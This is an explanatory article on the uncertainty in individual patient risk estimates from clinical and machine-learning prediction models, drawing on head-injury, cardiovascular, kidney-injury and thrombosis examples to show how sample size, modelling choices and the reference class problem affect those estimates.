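# Uncertainty in individual risk estimates from clinical and AI prediction models

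## What a predicted risk means and what can be uncertain about it

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and scan findings, and returns the probability that the patient has a disease or will suffer a particular event within a stated time. The facts are called predictors, and the probability is the patient's risk estimate. Researchers publish thousands of these models every year. British general practitioners, for example, use QRISK3 to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease before discussing statins. Some models are regression equations that fit on a page, while others are built with machine learning, which medical papers often call artificial intelligence. Most models return a single number with no indication of how far off it could be.

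The CRASH calculator for head injuries is an exception, because it reports an uncertainty interval with the risk. The MRC CRASH Trial Collaborators (2008), in *Predicting outcome after traumatic brain injury*, built it from the records of 10,008 adults in a trial of steroid treatment. The basic version uses the patient's age, the Glasgow coma score (a scale of consciousness from 3 to 15), whether the pupils react to light, and whether there is a major injury outside the head. A second version adds CT scan findings. Both give the risk of death within 14 days and the risk of an "unfavourable outcome" (death, a vegetative state or severe disability) at six months. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) shows the output for a hypothetical 54-year-old, whose risk of unfavourable outcome is 59%, with a 95% uncertainty interval from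 47.7% to 69.3%. Roughly, the interval holds the risks that the trial data could reasonably support for a patient like this one, if the form of the equation is right.

IMPACT, a model that Steyerberg, Mushkudiani and colleagues developed on 8,509 patients from 11 studies in *Predicting Outcome after Traumatic Brain Injury* (2008), predicts the same outcome. The paper plots 95% confidence bands around its risk curves, but the online calculator omits them, so a doctor who reads 59% there cannot tell whether the data would also fit 55% or 85%.

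However, an interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. *Comparison of two prognostic calculators predicting functional independence* (Ravi, Moosa and colleagues, 2026) applied CRASH and IMPACT to the same 79 New Zealand patients with severe head injury, and IMPACT's estimates averaged about 10 percentage points lower. The study included only patients who survived to finish rehabilitation, so it cannot show which calculator is more accurate. But a doctor could not have seen the gap from the CRASH interval, because that interval is calculated as if the CRASH equation were correct.

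### From patient characteristics to a probability

CRASH and IMPACT both use logistic regression. The method gives each predictor a weight, adds up the weighted values together with a constant, and converts the total (the linear predictor, LP) into a probability:

LP = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−LP))

The total can be any number, and the second line converts it to a risk between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a risk of 0.50, a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Standard training finds the weights that make the outcomes of the training patients most probable.

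Each weight can be read directly as an odds ratio. In the basic CRASH model for high-income countries, the MRC CRASH Trial Collaborators found that the odds of an unfavourable outcome are 3.28 times as high for a patient with no pupil reaction as for a patient whose pupils both react. If a patient would have a 20% risk with both pupils reacting, the odds are 0.25. With no pupil reaction, the odds rise to 0.25 × 3.28 = 0.82, which is a risk of 45%.

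IMPACT rounds its weights into points, so a full calculation is short. Steyerberg and colleagues give the example of a 35-year-old whose limbs flex abnormally in response to pain and whose pupils both react. The patient scores 1 point for age, 4 for the motor response and 0 for the pupils, a total of 5. The core model's linear predictor for an unfavourable outcome is LP = −1.62 + 0.299 × 5 = −0.125, which gives a risk of 0.47.

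A regression equation can represent only the relationships between predictors and outcome that its developers include in it. In the CRASH data, the odds of early death did not change with age until 40 and rose steadily afterwards, so the developers built that pattern into the equation. They also fitted separate equations for richer and poorer countries, because the strength of several predictors differed between the two settings.

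A decision tree can find such patterns without the developer specifying them. The algorithm looks for the yes-or-no question (such as "older than 40?") that best separates training patients with the event from those without it, splits the patients by their answers, and repeats the search within each group. A new patient's predicted risk is the event rate among the training patients in the same final group. A random forest averages many trees, and the developer chooses how many to grow and how deep they may go. A neural network passes the predictor values through layers of weighted sums, applies a non-linear function to each sum, and usually finishes with the same logistic step as above. The flexibility of these methods lets them capture relations that the developer did not specify, but it also makes them more prone to picking up patterns that exist only by chance in the training sample.

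### What risk can mean for one person

Suppose a model estimates a patient's five-year risk of death at 0.3. Riley and colleagues suggest that a doctor might say that, among 100 people with the same characteristics as the patient, the model leads us to expect 30 to die and 70 to survive. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* describes a 30% cancer risk slightly differently, as 30 malignancies among 100 women with that predicted risk. The difference matters because women with the same predicted risk can have quite different characteristics; one may be old with a small tumour and another young with a large one.

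With either wording, the predicted risk describes a group. *Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer* draws the strict conclusion that a patient given an estimate of 11% should not interpret it as their own risk.

A patient also belongs to more than one group. The 35-year-old with the IMPACT risk of 0.47 had also suffered a lack of oxygen before admission, and the CT scan showed a mass lesion and bleeding around the brain. The extended IMPACT model includes these facts, which raise the score to 10 points. LP becomes −2.10 + 0.276 × 10 = 0.66, and the risk is also 0.66. Both risks can be correct, because 0.47 is the rate among patients with this age, motor response and pupil reaction, whatever their scans show, and 0.66 is the rate among those who also have these scan findings and the oxygen loss.

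Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn stated it in the nineteenth century, and *Risk and Blameworthiness by Degree* quotes his observation that each individual thing has "an indefinite number of properties or attributes observable in it" and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Each class may have its own event rate.

The obvious answer is to use the narrowest class, the one that takes in everything we know about the patient. It helps up to a point. Every added characteristic leaves fewer comparable patients from whom to estimate the rate, and the class of people who match the patient in every respect has one member, whose event rate will turn out to be 0 or 1. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, adds that valid models with different risk factors often give the same person very different risks,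 and that there is no unique way to distribute a population's risk among its members. An invented population of 400 people shows how this comes about. Two risk factors, A and B, divide it into four groups of 100:

| | Without B | With B | Rate if the model uses only A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without A | 5 events | 15 events | 10% |
| With A | 15 events | 45 events | 30% |
| Rate if the model uses only B | 10% | 30% | |

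Models that use different predictors can give the same person different risks without any of them being mistaken. For a person with A but not B, a model that uses only A gives a risk of 30%, a model that uses only B gives 10%, and a model that uses both gives 15%.

Whether the person still has a single risk of their own depends on what probability is. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) distinguishes "groupist" views, in which probability belongs primarily to groups, from "individualist" views, in which a single case can have its own probability, for example as someone's degree of belief or as a physical tendency. An individualist can treat the rates in the table as evidence about the person's own risk. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) disagree, holding that truly individual risks do not exist.

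Statisticians can work without settling this. They can fix the list of predictors and define a person's true risk as the share of people with the same predictor values who would have the outcome. An estimate can then be right or wrong about that share. Nobody can observe one person's true risk, only whether that person has the outcome, and the true risk would be different with another list of predictors.

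### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

If a study of millions of patients established, with negligible error, that the true risk of death for people like you is 30%, you still would not know whether you would be among the 30 in every 100 who die. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and a larger study would not reduce it. If the 30% instead came from a study of 200 patients, and the data fit any risk from 10% to 55%, the risk itself would also be uncertain. This is epistemic uncertainty, and the CRASH interval from 0.477 to 0.693 expresses part of it. The interval would shrink towards a point if the trial grew without limit, but the 54-year-old's outcome would be as uncertain as before.

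A confidence interval for a predicted risk describes uncertainty about the risk itself, which is easy to confuse with chance variation in the number of events. *Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer* explains confidence intervals by noting that a different hundred patients with an 11% risk might have 10 or 12 events instead of 11. But the count would vary even if the true risk were known to be exactly 11%, and it would vary more than that, mostly between 5 and 17.

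A little algebra shows how the two kinds fit together. Let p be the unknown true risk and m the average of its plausible values. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is then

m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

where the first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second the epistemic part. If p is certainly 0.3, the parts are 0.21 and 0. If p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the average is again 0.3, and the parts are 0.17 and 0.04. The total is 0.21 both times. So far as a bet on this one patient's outcome goes, the two situations are the same, and much of the dispute over whether patients and doctors need to see intervals goes back to this fact.

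Which uncertainty counts as aleatoric also depends on the predictors. Aleatoric uncertainty, which textbooks describe as irreducible, is irreducible only for a given set of predictors. For example, the difference between head-injured patients with and without a mass lesion counts as chance before the CT scan, but after the scan it can be used as a predictor.

Barreñada and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into three types by source. Estimation uncertainty arises because the developers trained the model on one finite sample, and another sample of the same size from the same population would have given different weights. Model uncertainty arises because the developers had to choose a method, predictors and settings, and another competent team might have chosen differently. Applicability uncertainty arises because hospitals measure predictors and outcomes differently and treat different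 kinds of patients, and all of this changes over time. Ordinary confidence intervals, including the CRASH interval, cover only estimation uncertainty. In the ovarian cancer data that Barreñada and colleagues analysed, estimation uncertainty was the smaller part once training samples were large.

### Calibration, the c-statistic and the risk threshold

Developers rarely report any of this. They report how well the model does across a whole group of patients, mostly with two measures.

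Calibration is the agreement between estimated risks and observed event rates. If 100 patients each have an estimate of 20% and about 20 of them have the event, the model is well calibrated at that level. If 35 do, the estimates are too low.

The c-statistic measures how well the model ranks patients. It is the proportion of all pairs of one patient who had the event and one who did not in which the patient with the event had the higher estimate. Suppose two patients with the event had estimates of 0.40 and 0.15, and three without it had estimates of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. The model ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, all except the pair with 0.15 and 0.30, so the c-statistic is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 means the model ranks patients no better than chance. Dividing all five estimates by ten would not change the c-statistic, because it depends only on their order.

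To act on an estimate, a doctor also needs a risk threshold, the risk above which treatment, biopsy or another step seems worthwhile. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, give the example of a general practitioner who considers a statin once the estimated cardiovascular risk reaches 10%. Choosing that threshold implies a value judgement that treating one person who would have had the event is worth treating nine who would not. How much a given interval matters also depends on the threshold. For the 54-year-old with the head injury, the whole CRASH interval lies above a threshold of 0.4 but includes a threshold of 0.5.

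A model can be well calibrated and have a high c-statistic while its estimate for a particular patient is far from that patient's true risk. Calibration compares averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that of 100 patients with an estimate of 20%, half have a true risk of 5% and half have a true risk of 35%. The expected number of events is 2.5 + 17.5 = 20, so calibration looks perfect even though every patient's estimate is off by 15 percentage points. The c-statistic is also an average, taken over all the pairs, so one patient's estimate can change a lot with little effect on it. In the population of 400 above, the model with only A and the model with only B are both perfectly calibrated and both have a c-statistic of 0.66, but their estimates differ by a factor of three for half the people.

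A version of this point appears in the philosophical debate on fair algorithms, where many writers assume that if a score is calibrated within each social group, it means the same probability for any individual, whatever their group. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that these writers give no argument for inferring an individual's probability from a group's rate, and that the inference faces the reference class problem. The objection also applies to patients. If a model is calibrated, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk will have the outcome, but each of them also belongs to other groups with different rates.

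### The GUSTO-I data

Researchers need a dataset large enough to stand in for a whole population, so that they can draw small samples from it and see how much one person's estimate changes while the group measures stay the same. Many use GUSTO-I, a large trial of clot-dissolving treatments for heart attack, whose data are free to download. It has 40,830 patients, of whom 2,851 (7.0%) died within 30 days. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) uses seven predictors from the trial: age, sex, high blood pressure, low blood pressure, a fast heart rate, an earlier heart attack, and the number of electrocardiogram leads that show a typical sign of heart damage. A plain logistic regression on all the patients has a c-statistic of 0.8.

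As *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* points out, few developers have a sample as large as GUSTO-I, and a model trained on all of it has little estimation uncertainty left. Drawing a few hundred of its patients at random recreates the more usual situation. Riley and colleagues (2023) did this with 500 patients, 35 of whom had died, and repeatedly refitted the model on samples redrawn from those 500. The c-statistic varied little, with 95% of its values between 0.77 and 0.82, but for a patient with a 20% risk of death under the original model, the refitted models' estimates ranged from about 0 to 80%.

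## Uncertainty from the size and make-up of the training sample

Estimation uncertainty arises because a model's weights depend on how many sampled patients with each characteristic have the event, which varies by chance. Suppose a tenth of heart attack patients arrive with low blood pressure, and 20% of those die. A sample of 500 contains about 50 such patients, of whom 10 die on average. The number of deaths will usually be between 5 and 16, giving a death rate between 10% and 32%. In a sample of 50,000, the rate will usually be between 19% and 21%.

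A regression model turns such rates into weights, and the errors in the weights add up in the linear predictor. With another sample, the same method may also select different predictors or grow trees that split at different points. Riley and colleagues therefore describe any published model as one of a "multiverse" of models that the same team could have produced from samples of the same size. A patient's estimate is stable if most of those models would give about the same number.

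### Four levels of stability

Riley and Collins distinguish four levels at which a model can be stable or unstable: the average estimated risk in the whole population, the distribution of estimated risks, the average estimated risk in a subgroup, and the estimated risk for one individual. Because errors cancel in averages, a model's average estimate for the population can be stable even when its estimates for individuals are very unstable.

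They demonstrated this with a simulation, in which the researcher knows everyone's true risk. Each simulated person has one real predictor, X, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The true linear predictor is X. Half the population has the event, and the true equation has a c-statistic of about 0.86. Each person also has ten noise variables, which are random numbers unrelated to the outcome. The modelling method has to identify which of the 11 candidate variables predicts the outcome.

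Riley and Collins used logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which fits the weights to the training outcomes while keeping their total size small. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero and sets some to exactly zero, which should remove much of the noise. They trained 1,000 models at each of several sample sizes from 50 to 5,000, using a fresh sample for each model, and applied all the models to the same 100,000 new people.

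The models' average risk estimates quickly got closer to the true population average of 0.5 as the sample size increased. With samples of 50 people, 95% of the models had an average estimate between 0.36 and 0.64. This range narrowed to between 0.42 and 0.58 with 100 people, and between 0.49 and 0.51 with 5,000. The sizes tested included 385, the smallest sample that estimates the overall risk to within 0.05.

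The distribution of estimates varied more. Two models trained on 100 people each could distribute the same population quite differently between low and high risks, and calibration curves at that sample size varied widely. The curves were more stable with samples of 385 or more. The lasso had a smaller average error than a regression that kept all 11 candidate predictors, but its error varied more from sample to sample.

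Models trained on 100 people mostly estimated an average risk between 0.1 and 0.3 for the subgroup with X below −1, whose true risks are all under 0.27. One model's average estimate for this subgroup could therefore be three times another's.

Individual estimates varied the most. With samples of 100, one person with a true risk of about 0.5 received estimates from 0.14 to 0.85. Riley and Collins also tracked the estimates for nine people with true risks from 0.1 to 0.9. With samples of 50 or 100, the estimates for most of the nine ranged from 0 to 1. With samples of 385, the calibration curves looked acceptable, but the individual estimates were still widely scattered. The scatter narrowed at 500 and 1,000, but even at 5,000, estimates for the person with a true risk of 0.5 could still be about 0.1 too high or too low.

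Two people with the same X have the same true risk, even if their noise variables differ. A model that mistakenly gives weight to one of those variables will estimate different risks for them, and a model trained on another sample may rank them in the opposite order.

The simulation is easier than real life because the fitted equation has the right form and the one real predictor is strong. It is also harder, since few clinical teams would give a model ten useless candidate predictors for every useful one.

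### Cardiovascular risk scores

Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores*, ran a similar experiment with real patient records. They treated 1,865,079 women and 1,790,582 men from British general practices as the whole population. For each sex, they fitted a Cox model, a regression for the time until an event, with nine predictors such as age, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. The ten-year cardiovascular risk from this model served as each person's reference risk. They then drew 1,000 samples of each of several sizes, refitted the model to every sample, and calculated risks for a separate group of patients registered in 2016.

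All the models used the same nine predictors, so their disagreement comes from sampling alone, not from the reference class problem.

The two smallest samples of women followed published rules for sample size. The sample of 2,954 provides ten events for each weight in the model, an old rule of thumb, and the sample of 1,434 is the minimum under a newer formula. For women at each reference risk, the table gives the median width, in percentage points, of the range that held the middle 90% of a woman's 1,000 estimates. The last column shows how often a model estimated a risk below 10%, the British threshold for offering statins, for a patient whose reference risk was 14–15%.

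| Women in the training sample | Reference risk 4–5% | 9–10% | 14–15% | 19–20% | Patients at 14–15% placed below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,434 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 21.9 | 29.2 | 26.9% |
| 2,954 | 4.6 | 9.6 | 14.5 | 19.4 | 16.2% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 7.9 | 10.6 | 2.5% |
| 50,000 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 | under 0.01% |

The range was about half as wide as the risk itself with 10,000 women, and about one and a half times as wide with 1,434. With the smaller sample, a patient well above the threshold would not have been offered a statin under more than a quarter of the models. The results for men were similar but slightly more stable.

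The group measures showed little of the uncertainty in individual estimates. The median c-statistic for women was 0.857 with the smallest samples and 0.868 with the largest. Even with 1,434 women, a typical model's estimates differed from the reference risks by only 1.75 percentage points on average, because most women have low risks and so contribute small errors.

Choosing a model that performs well would not solve the problem either. Among the models trained on 10,000 women, Pate and colleagues selected the top third by c-statistic. For women at 9–10% risk, this narrowed the range only from 5.2 to 4.3 percentage points. Selecting the third with the best overall calibration narrowed it to 4.8 points, and selecting the third closest to the reference risks, which is possible only in such an experiment, narrowed it to 4.0.

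Models in use differ greatly in sample size. QRISK3's developers had data on about four million women and nearly as many men, so sampling error matters little for most of their patients. The American pooled cohort equations, which guide the same decision in the United States, come from data on 9,098 white women and 11,240 white men, but only 2,641 African-American women and 1,647 African-American men. The sample of African-American men was close to the smallest that Pate and colleagues tried, although the widths in the table do not apply directly to the American equations because the American cohorts had different event rates and predictors.

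### What widens the spread

The number of events matters more than the number of patients when events are rare. For a simple event rate, the variance of the estimated log-odds is roughly

1 / (number of events) + 1 / (number of non-events)

With 20 events among 1,000 patients, this is 0.050 + 0.001 = 0.051. Adding 9,000 patients without the event only lowers it to 0.0501. *Logistic regression models for patient-level prediction based on massive observational data* (2020) shows the same pattern in the c-statistics of models for many outcomes. Most models stopped improving between 100,000 and 300,000 patients, but those for rare outcomes were still unstable beyond that. When the researchers plotted performance against the number of events instead, the curves levelled off much more consistently.

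Each additional candidate predictor adds a weight to estimate from the same events and makes the model more likely to fit a chance pattern. Candidates that the method drops also add uncertainty, because it might have kept them with a different sample. Riley and Collins added 20 noise variables to the seven GUSTO-I predictors in a sample with 53 deaths. In many refits, even the lasso kept some of the noise variables and dropped some of the real predictors.

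Predictors that explain little of the outcome have a similar effect, because their real associations with it are no larger than the chance associations in a small sample. A weak predictor may then be included in the model with one sample but not with the next, or receive a weight several times too large.

Flexible methods also widen the spread. In *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on simulated data for women with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. They used an existing equation with nine predictors to set each woman's true risk of complications, which averaged 0.68. They then trained 1,000 models of each kind on samples of 75 and 456 women and applied them to 100,000 other simulated women. In the table, "width" is the average width of a woman's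 95% uncertainty interval, and "error" is the average distance between her estimate and her true risk.

| Method | Width, 75 women | Width, 456 women | Error, 456 women | C-statistic, 456 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.051 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression, ridge penalty | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.048 | 0.74 |
| Logistic regression, lasso penalty | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.051 | 0.74 |
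| Random forest, trees 3 questions deep | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.090 | 0.72 |
| Random forest, trees 15 questions deep | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.112 | 0.69 |
| Gradient boosting, trees 15 questions deep | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

The ridge penalty, like the lasso, shrinks weights towards zero, but it keeps every predictor. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. With trees this deep, it can fit nearly every chance feature of the training sample, and training on six times as many women did not narrow its intervals at all. Shallower trees might have done much better.

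A model's predictions can be stable across training samples and still be wrong. With training samples of 456 women, the shallow random forest had the narrowest intervals, but its error was nearly twice that of the regressions. Trees with only three questions cannot reproduce the true equation, so the forests made similar mistakes in every sample.

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, also found that a patient's estimates varied more with more flexible models, even when the models performed almost equally well. Their simulated patients had five predictors, three of which affected the outcome. They trained each kind of model on 100 samples of 500 patients and measured the range that held the middle 95% of a patient's estimates. For patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, the range was 0.26 wide with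 plain logistic regression, 0.39 with a small neural network and 0.49 with a larger one. All three classified about 73% of patients correctly. With samples of 5,000 patients, the widths fell to 0.08, 0.13 and 0.15.

Miller and Blume also tried a logistic regression with squares and products of the predictors, which has 21 weights instead of 6. With 500 patients, its range was 0.41 wide, slightly wider than the small network's. The width of the range therefore depends on how many patterns a model can fit, whether or not it counts as machine learning. Both simulations favour plain regression, because a logistic equation generated the outcomes and left no irregular patterns for the flexible methods to find. But in real ovarian tumour data, Barreñada and colleagues also found that tree-based models were less stable than logistic regression and gained less from larger samples.

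Developers use penalties and average many trees partly to reduce instability. Riley and colleagues argue in the "multiverse" paper that these techniques reduce it but do not remove it. They all draw on the same limited sample unless the developer adds outside information.

### Why uncertainty differs between patients

The same model can give two patients intervals of very different widths, partly because of the shape of the logistic curve. An error of d in the linear predictor changes a risk of p by roughly p(1 − p) × d, so an error of 0.5 moves a risk of 0.50 by about 0.125 but a risk of 0.10 by about 0.045. In Miller and Blume's simulation, the range for plain logistic regression at 500 patients was 0.26 in the middle of the risk scale and 0.10 for patients with true risks below 0.1. Pate and colleagues' ranges grew almost in proportion to risk for much the same reason, since p(1 − p) is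 close to p when p is small.

The uncertainty in a patient's risk estimate also depends on how many people in the training sample resemble the patient. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes from three yes-or-no predictors: loss of feeling in the foot, a missing foot pulse, and an earlier ulcer or amputation. More than half of patients have none of these, and only 2.1% have all three, which is about 10 people in a sample of 453. Patients with all three have a true risk of 0.49 under the model. The researchers calculated that a model trained on 453 people would give these patients a 95% interval from 0.28 to 0.70, a width of 0.42, compared with an average width of 0.08 across all patients.

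Data from the ten people alone would give an even wider interval, from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. The model's interval is narrower because it estimates the weight of a missing pulse from everyone with a missing pulse, including those with no other sign. This works only if the effects add up on the log-odds scale. If having all three signs raises the log-odds by more than their separate effects combined, the interval is too narrow and centred on the wrong value.

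### The kidney injury example

Unequal uncertainty becomes a question of fairness when the rare characteristic is belonging to an ethnic minority. Riley and colleagues examined this issue in a model that predicts acute kidney injury within 48 hours, using the records of 20,413 intensive care patients in Boston. About 17% of the patients had the injury. The predictors were age, sex, ethnicity, and seven measurements such as creatinine and blood pressure.

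The researchers assumed a logistic equation in which White patients had a lower risk than every other group. Without training a model, they used a variance formula to calculate how precise the estimates would be with a training sample of 795 people, the minimum under their own earlier criteria. In the table, the numbers of patients are based on each group's share of the full dataset, and the probability of misclassification is for a risk threshold of 10%.

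| Ethnicity | Patients among 795 | Mean width of 95% interval | Mean probability of misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 575 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Unknown | 87 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Black | 62 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Hispanic | 28 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Other | 23 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Asian | 20 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| All patients | 795 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The smaller the group, the wider the interval. With a risk of around 20%, only about four of the 20 Asian patients would develop kidney injury, and the weight for Asian ethnicity depends on those few cases. The overall mean width of 0.17 does not show this because most patients are White.

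Small group size accounts for most of the gap in interval width, but the higher risk assumed for minority groups also has a modest effect, because it moves patients towards the middle of the scale, where intervals are wider. If the assumed weight was about 0.4, as it was for the other predictors in a version of the model without ethnicity, a White patient's risk of 15% would correspond to 21% for an Asian patient with the same measurements. By the p(1 − p) rule, that increase would widen the interval by about 30%, whereas the intervals for Asian patients were 2.7 times as wide as those for White patients.

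Ethnicity is only one of the things that make a patient unusual. Interval widths for individual White patients ranged from 0.002 to 0.71, and the widest interval for an Asian patient was 0.66, so some White patients had less certain estimates than any Asian patient.

Millar, Arnn and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Breast Cancer Risk Prediction*, found a similar pattern using four modelling methods and synthetic data on seven racial groups, the smallest of which made up 0.2% of the population. Minority groups were over-represented among the lowest-confidence predictions in a sample of 1,200 people, but this imbalance was much less apparent in a sample of 12,000. The researchers assigned the racial differences in risk arbitrarily, so the study illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence about real patients. They suggest basing the sample size on the number of people in the minority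 groups rather than the total.

In their paper on the uncertainty of risk estimates, Riley and colleagues argue that a model with very uncertain estimates for one group may be useless for that group or even harm it, for example by failing to flag patients who need treatment.

### Would leaving out ethnicity help?

Some developers leave ethnicity out of their models so that clinical decisions will not depend on race. In the kidney example, this removes the difference in interval width between groups. Riley and colleagues calculated that, with only 511 patients, the mean width would then be 0.17 for both White and Asian patients. The Asian patients' other characteristics were therefore not unusual enough to widen their intervals.

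But the shorter model, which omits ethnicity, estimates a different quantity: the event rate among all patients with the same age, sex and measurements, most of whom are White. Suppose that, for one set of measurements, the rate is 15% among White patients and 21% among Asian patients. The model will give both groups an estimate close to 15%. The interval around that estimate correctly describes the uncertainty about the combined rate, but not about how far the rate among Asian patients differs from it. A larger sample with the same ethnic mix would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still be about 6 points too low for Asian patients.

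If ethnicity makes no difference to risk once the measurements are known, leaving it out does not make the estimates less accurate. The wide intervals would then have come from estimating a weight that the model did not need. Whether dropping ethnicity removes uncertainty or only hides it therefore depends on whether the groups differ, and a sample of 795 is too small to tell. By a rough calculation, if the true odds ratio for Asian patients were 1.5, the estimate could easily fall between 0.5 and 4.5.

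A penalty that pulls the ethnicity weights towards zero narrows the intervals for small groups, but introduces some error if their risks differ. Including more patients from those groups is a more direct remedy. The full Boston dataset has 508 Asian patients, and Riley and colleagues consider the problem much smaller at that size. A hospital that prefers the model without ethnicity can check that model's calibration separately among Asian patients, but this also requires enough Asian patients with kidney injury to estimate their event rate.

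## Uncertainty from modelling choices and random training steps

Even when the training sample is large enough to make sampling error negligible, a patient's risk estimate depends on modelling choices, such as the type of model, the strength of a penalty and the handling of missing data. Some methods also use random numbers during training.

### The set of equally good models

Developers often compare models by their log loss. A patient with an estimated risk of q contributes −ln(q) to the loss if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not, and the model's loss is the average over all patients. Lower values are better. Miller and Blume define the set of equally good models as every model whose loss on test patients is within a small tolerance of the best:

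R(ε) = { f in H : L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε }

Here H is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is the test loss of model f, and ε is the tolerance. Many papers call the set of models within this tolerance the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) credits the formal definition to Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, and applies the tolerance to the training loss instead. Listing every member of the set is rarely feasible, so researchers fit many models and study the ones that perform well.

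A small tolerance still leaves room for large disagreements. Suppose a tenth of patients have a true risk of 20%, and a model gives them 30% but is right about everyone else. The expected loss for each of these patients rises by

0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7) = 0.026

so the average over all patients rises by only 0.0026. A second model could make the same mistake about a different tenth of patients. The two models would have the same loss, yet they would disagree by 10 percentage points about a fifth of the population. In Miller and Blume's simulation with 500 training patients, the loss of a single kind of model had a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.006 across training samples, so a difference of 0.0026 would be hard to notice.

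The number of good models does not determine how much their predictions differ. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), shuffling the training data or randomly switching off parts of a neural network during training generally produced larger sets of good models, but the models' predictions stayed fairly consistent.

### Five models for deep vein thrombosis

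*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compared five modelling techniques on 6,087 patients with leg symptoms, of whom 1,146 (19%) had a blood clot in a deep vein (deep vein thrombosis). Every model used the same six predictors: age, sex, active cancer, an earlier thrombosis, whether another diagnosis was at least as likely, and D-dimer, a blood test result that is usually raised when there is a clot. The reference class problem therefore cannot explain the models' disagreements.

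The techniques were logistic regression with and without a ridge penalty, a small neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine. A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between patients with and without the outcome, and a second regression turns its output into a probability.

For two of the patients, the estimates differed widely between models. Patient 195's estimated risk was 1.1% with plain logistic regression, 1.2% with the neural network, 2.8% with ridge regression, 10% with the support vector machine and 0% with the random forest. Patient 1142's estimated risk was 36% with plain logistic regression and 37% with the neural network, but 3% with the random forest.

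The researchers used a risk threshold of only 2% because a missed clot can travel to the lungs and kill. The last two columns of the table follow from the sensitivities, specificities and predictive values they report at this threshold.

| Model | C-statistic | Patients with an estimate below 2% | Thrombosis among those patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.84 | 26% | about 2% |
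| Logistic regression, ridge penalty | 0.84 | none | – |
| Neural network | 0.84 | 64% | about 5% |
| Support vector machine | 0.82 | none | – |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 69% | about 5% |

Three models with the same c-statistic would thus send all patients, three quarters of them or about a third of them for further tests.

Much of this disagreement comes from poor calibration. The random forest in this study reported the share of its trees that voted for thrombosis. In a group of patients with a 15% event rate, most trees will vote against thrombosis, so the vote share can be close to zero. The ridge penalty pulls estimates towards the average risk of 19%, which probably explains why no patient had an estimate below 2%. The researchers tuned the models to maximise the c-statistic, which does not measure calibration and so does not discourage an overly strong penalty.

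Yusufujiang and colleagues describe plain regression and the neural network as well calibrated across the range of risks, and attribute their different classifications to small differences near the threshold. The table suggests that calibration also matters. About 5% of the patients with network estimates below 2% had a thrombosis, but fewer than 2% would have if those estimates were well calibrated. An error of three points at the bottom of the scale can easily be missed on a calibration plot that covers risks from 0 to 70%.

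Developers can correct poor calibration by replacing each estimate with the event rate among patients who received similar estimates. Any disagreement that remains between models comes from ranking patients differently. The study does not report how large this disagreement is. It may well be small, because five of the six predictors have only two values, which leaves few patterns that the techniques could fit differently. The researchers also tested the models on the same patients they had trained them on, which tends to make flexible methods look more accurate than they are.

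### Earlier comparisons

*The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (2019) compared QRISK2, the predecessor of QRISK3, with five alternative models and found large disagreements in cardiovascular risk scores. For women with a QRISK2 risk of 3–4%, the average 95% confidence interval was narrow, from 3.3% to 3.6%, because the training sample was huge. One of the alternatives gave the middle 95% of the same women risks from 1.5% to 6.1%. For women with a QRISK2 risk of 9–10%, its range was 4.4% to 16.5%. The confidence interval omits this spread, part of which reflects the reference class problem because some of the models used different predictors.

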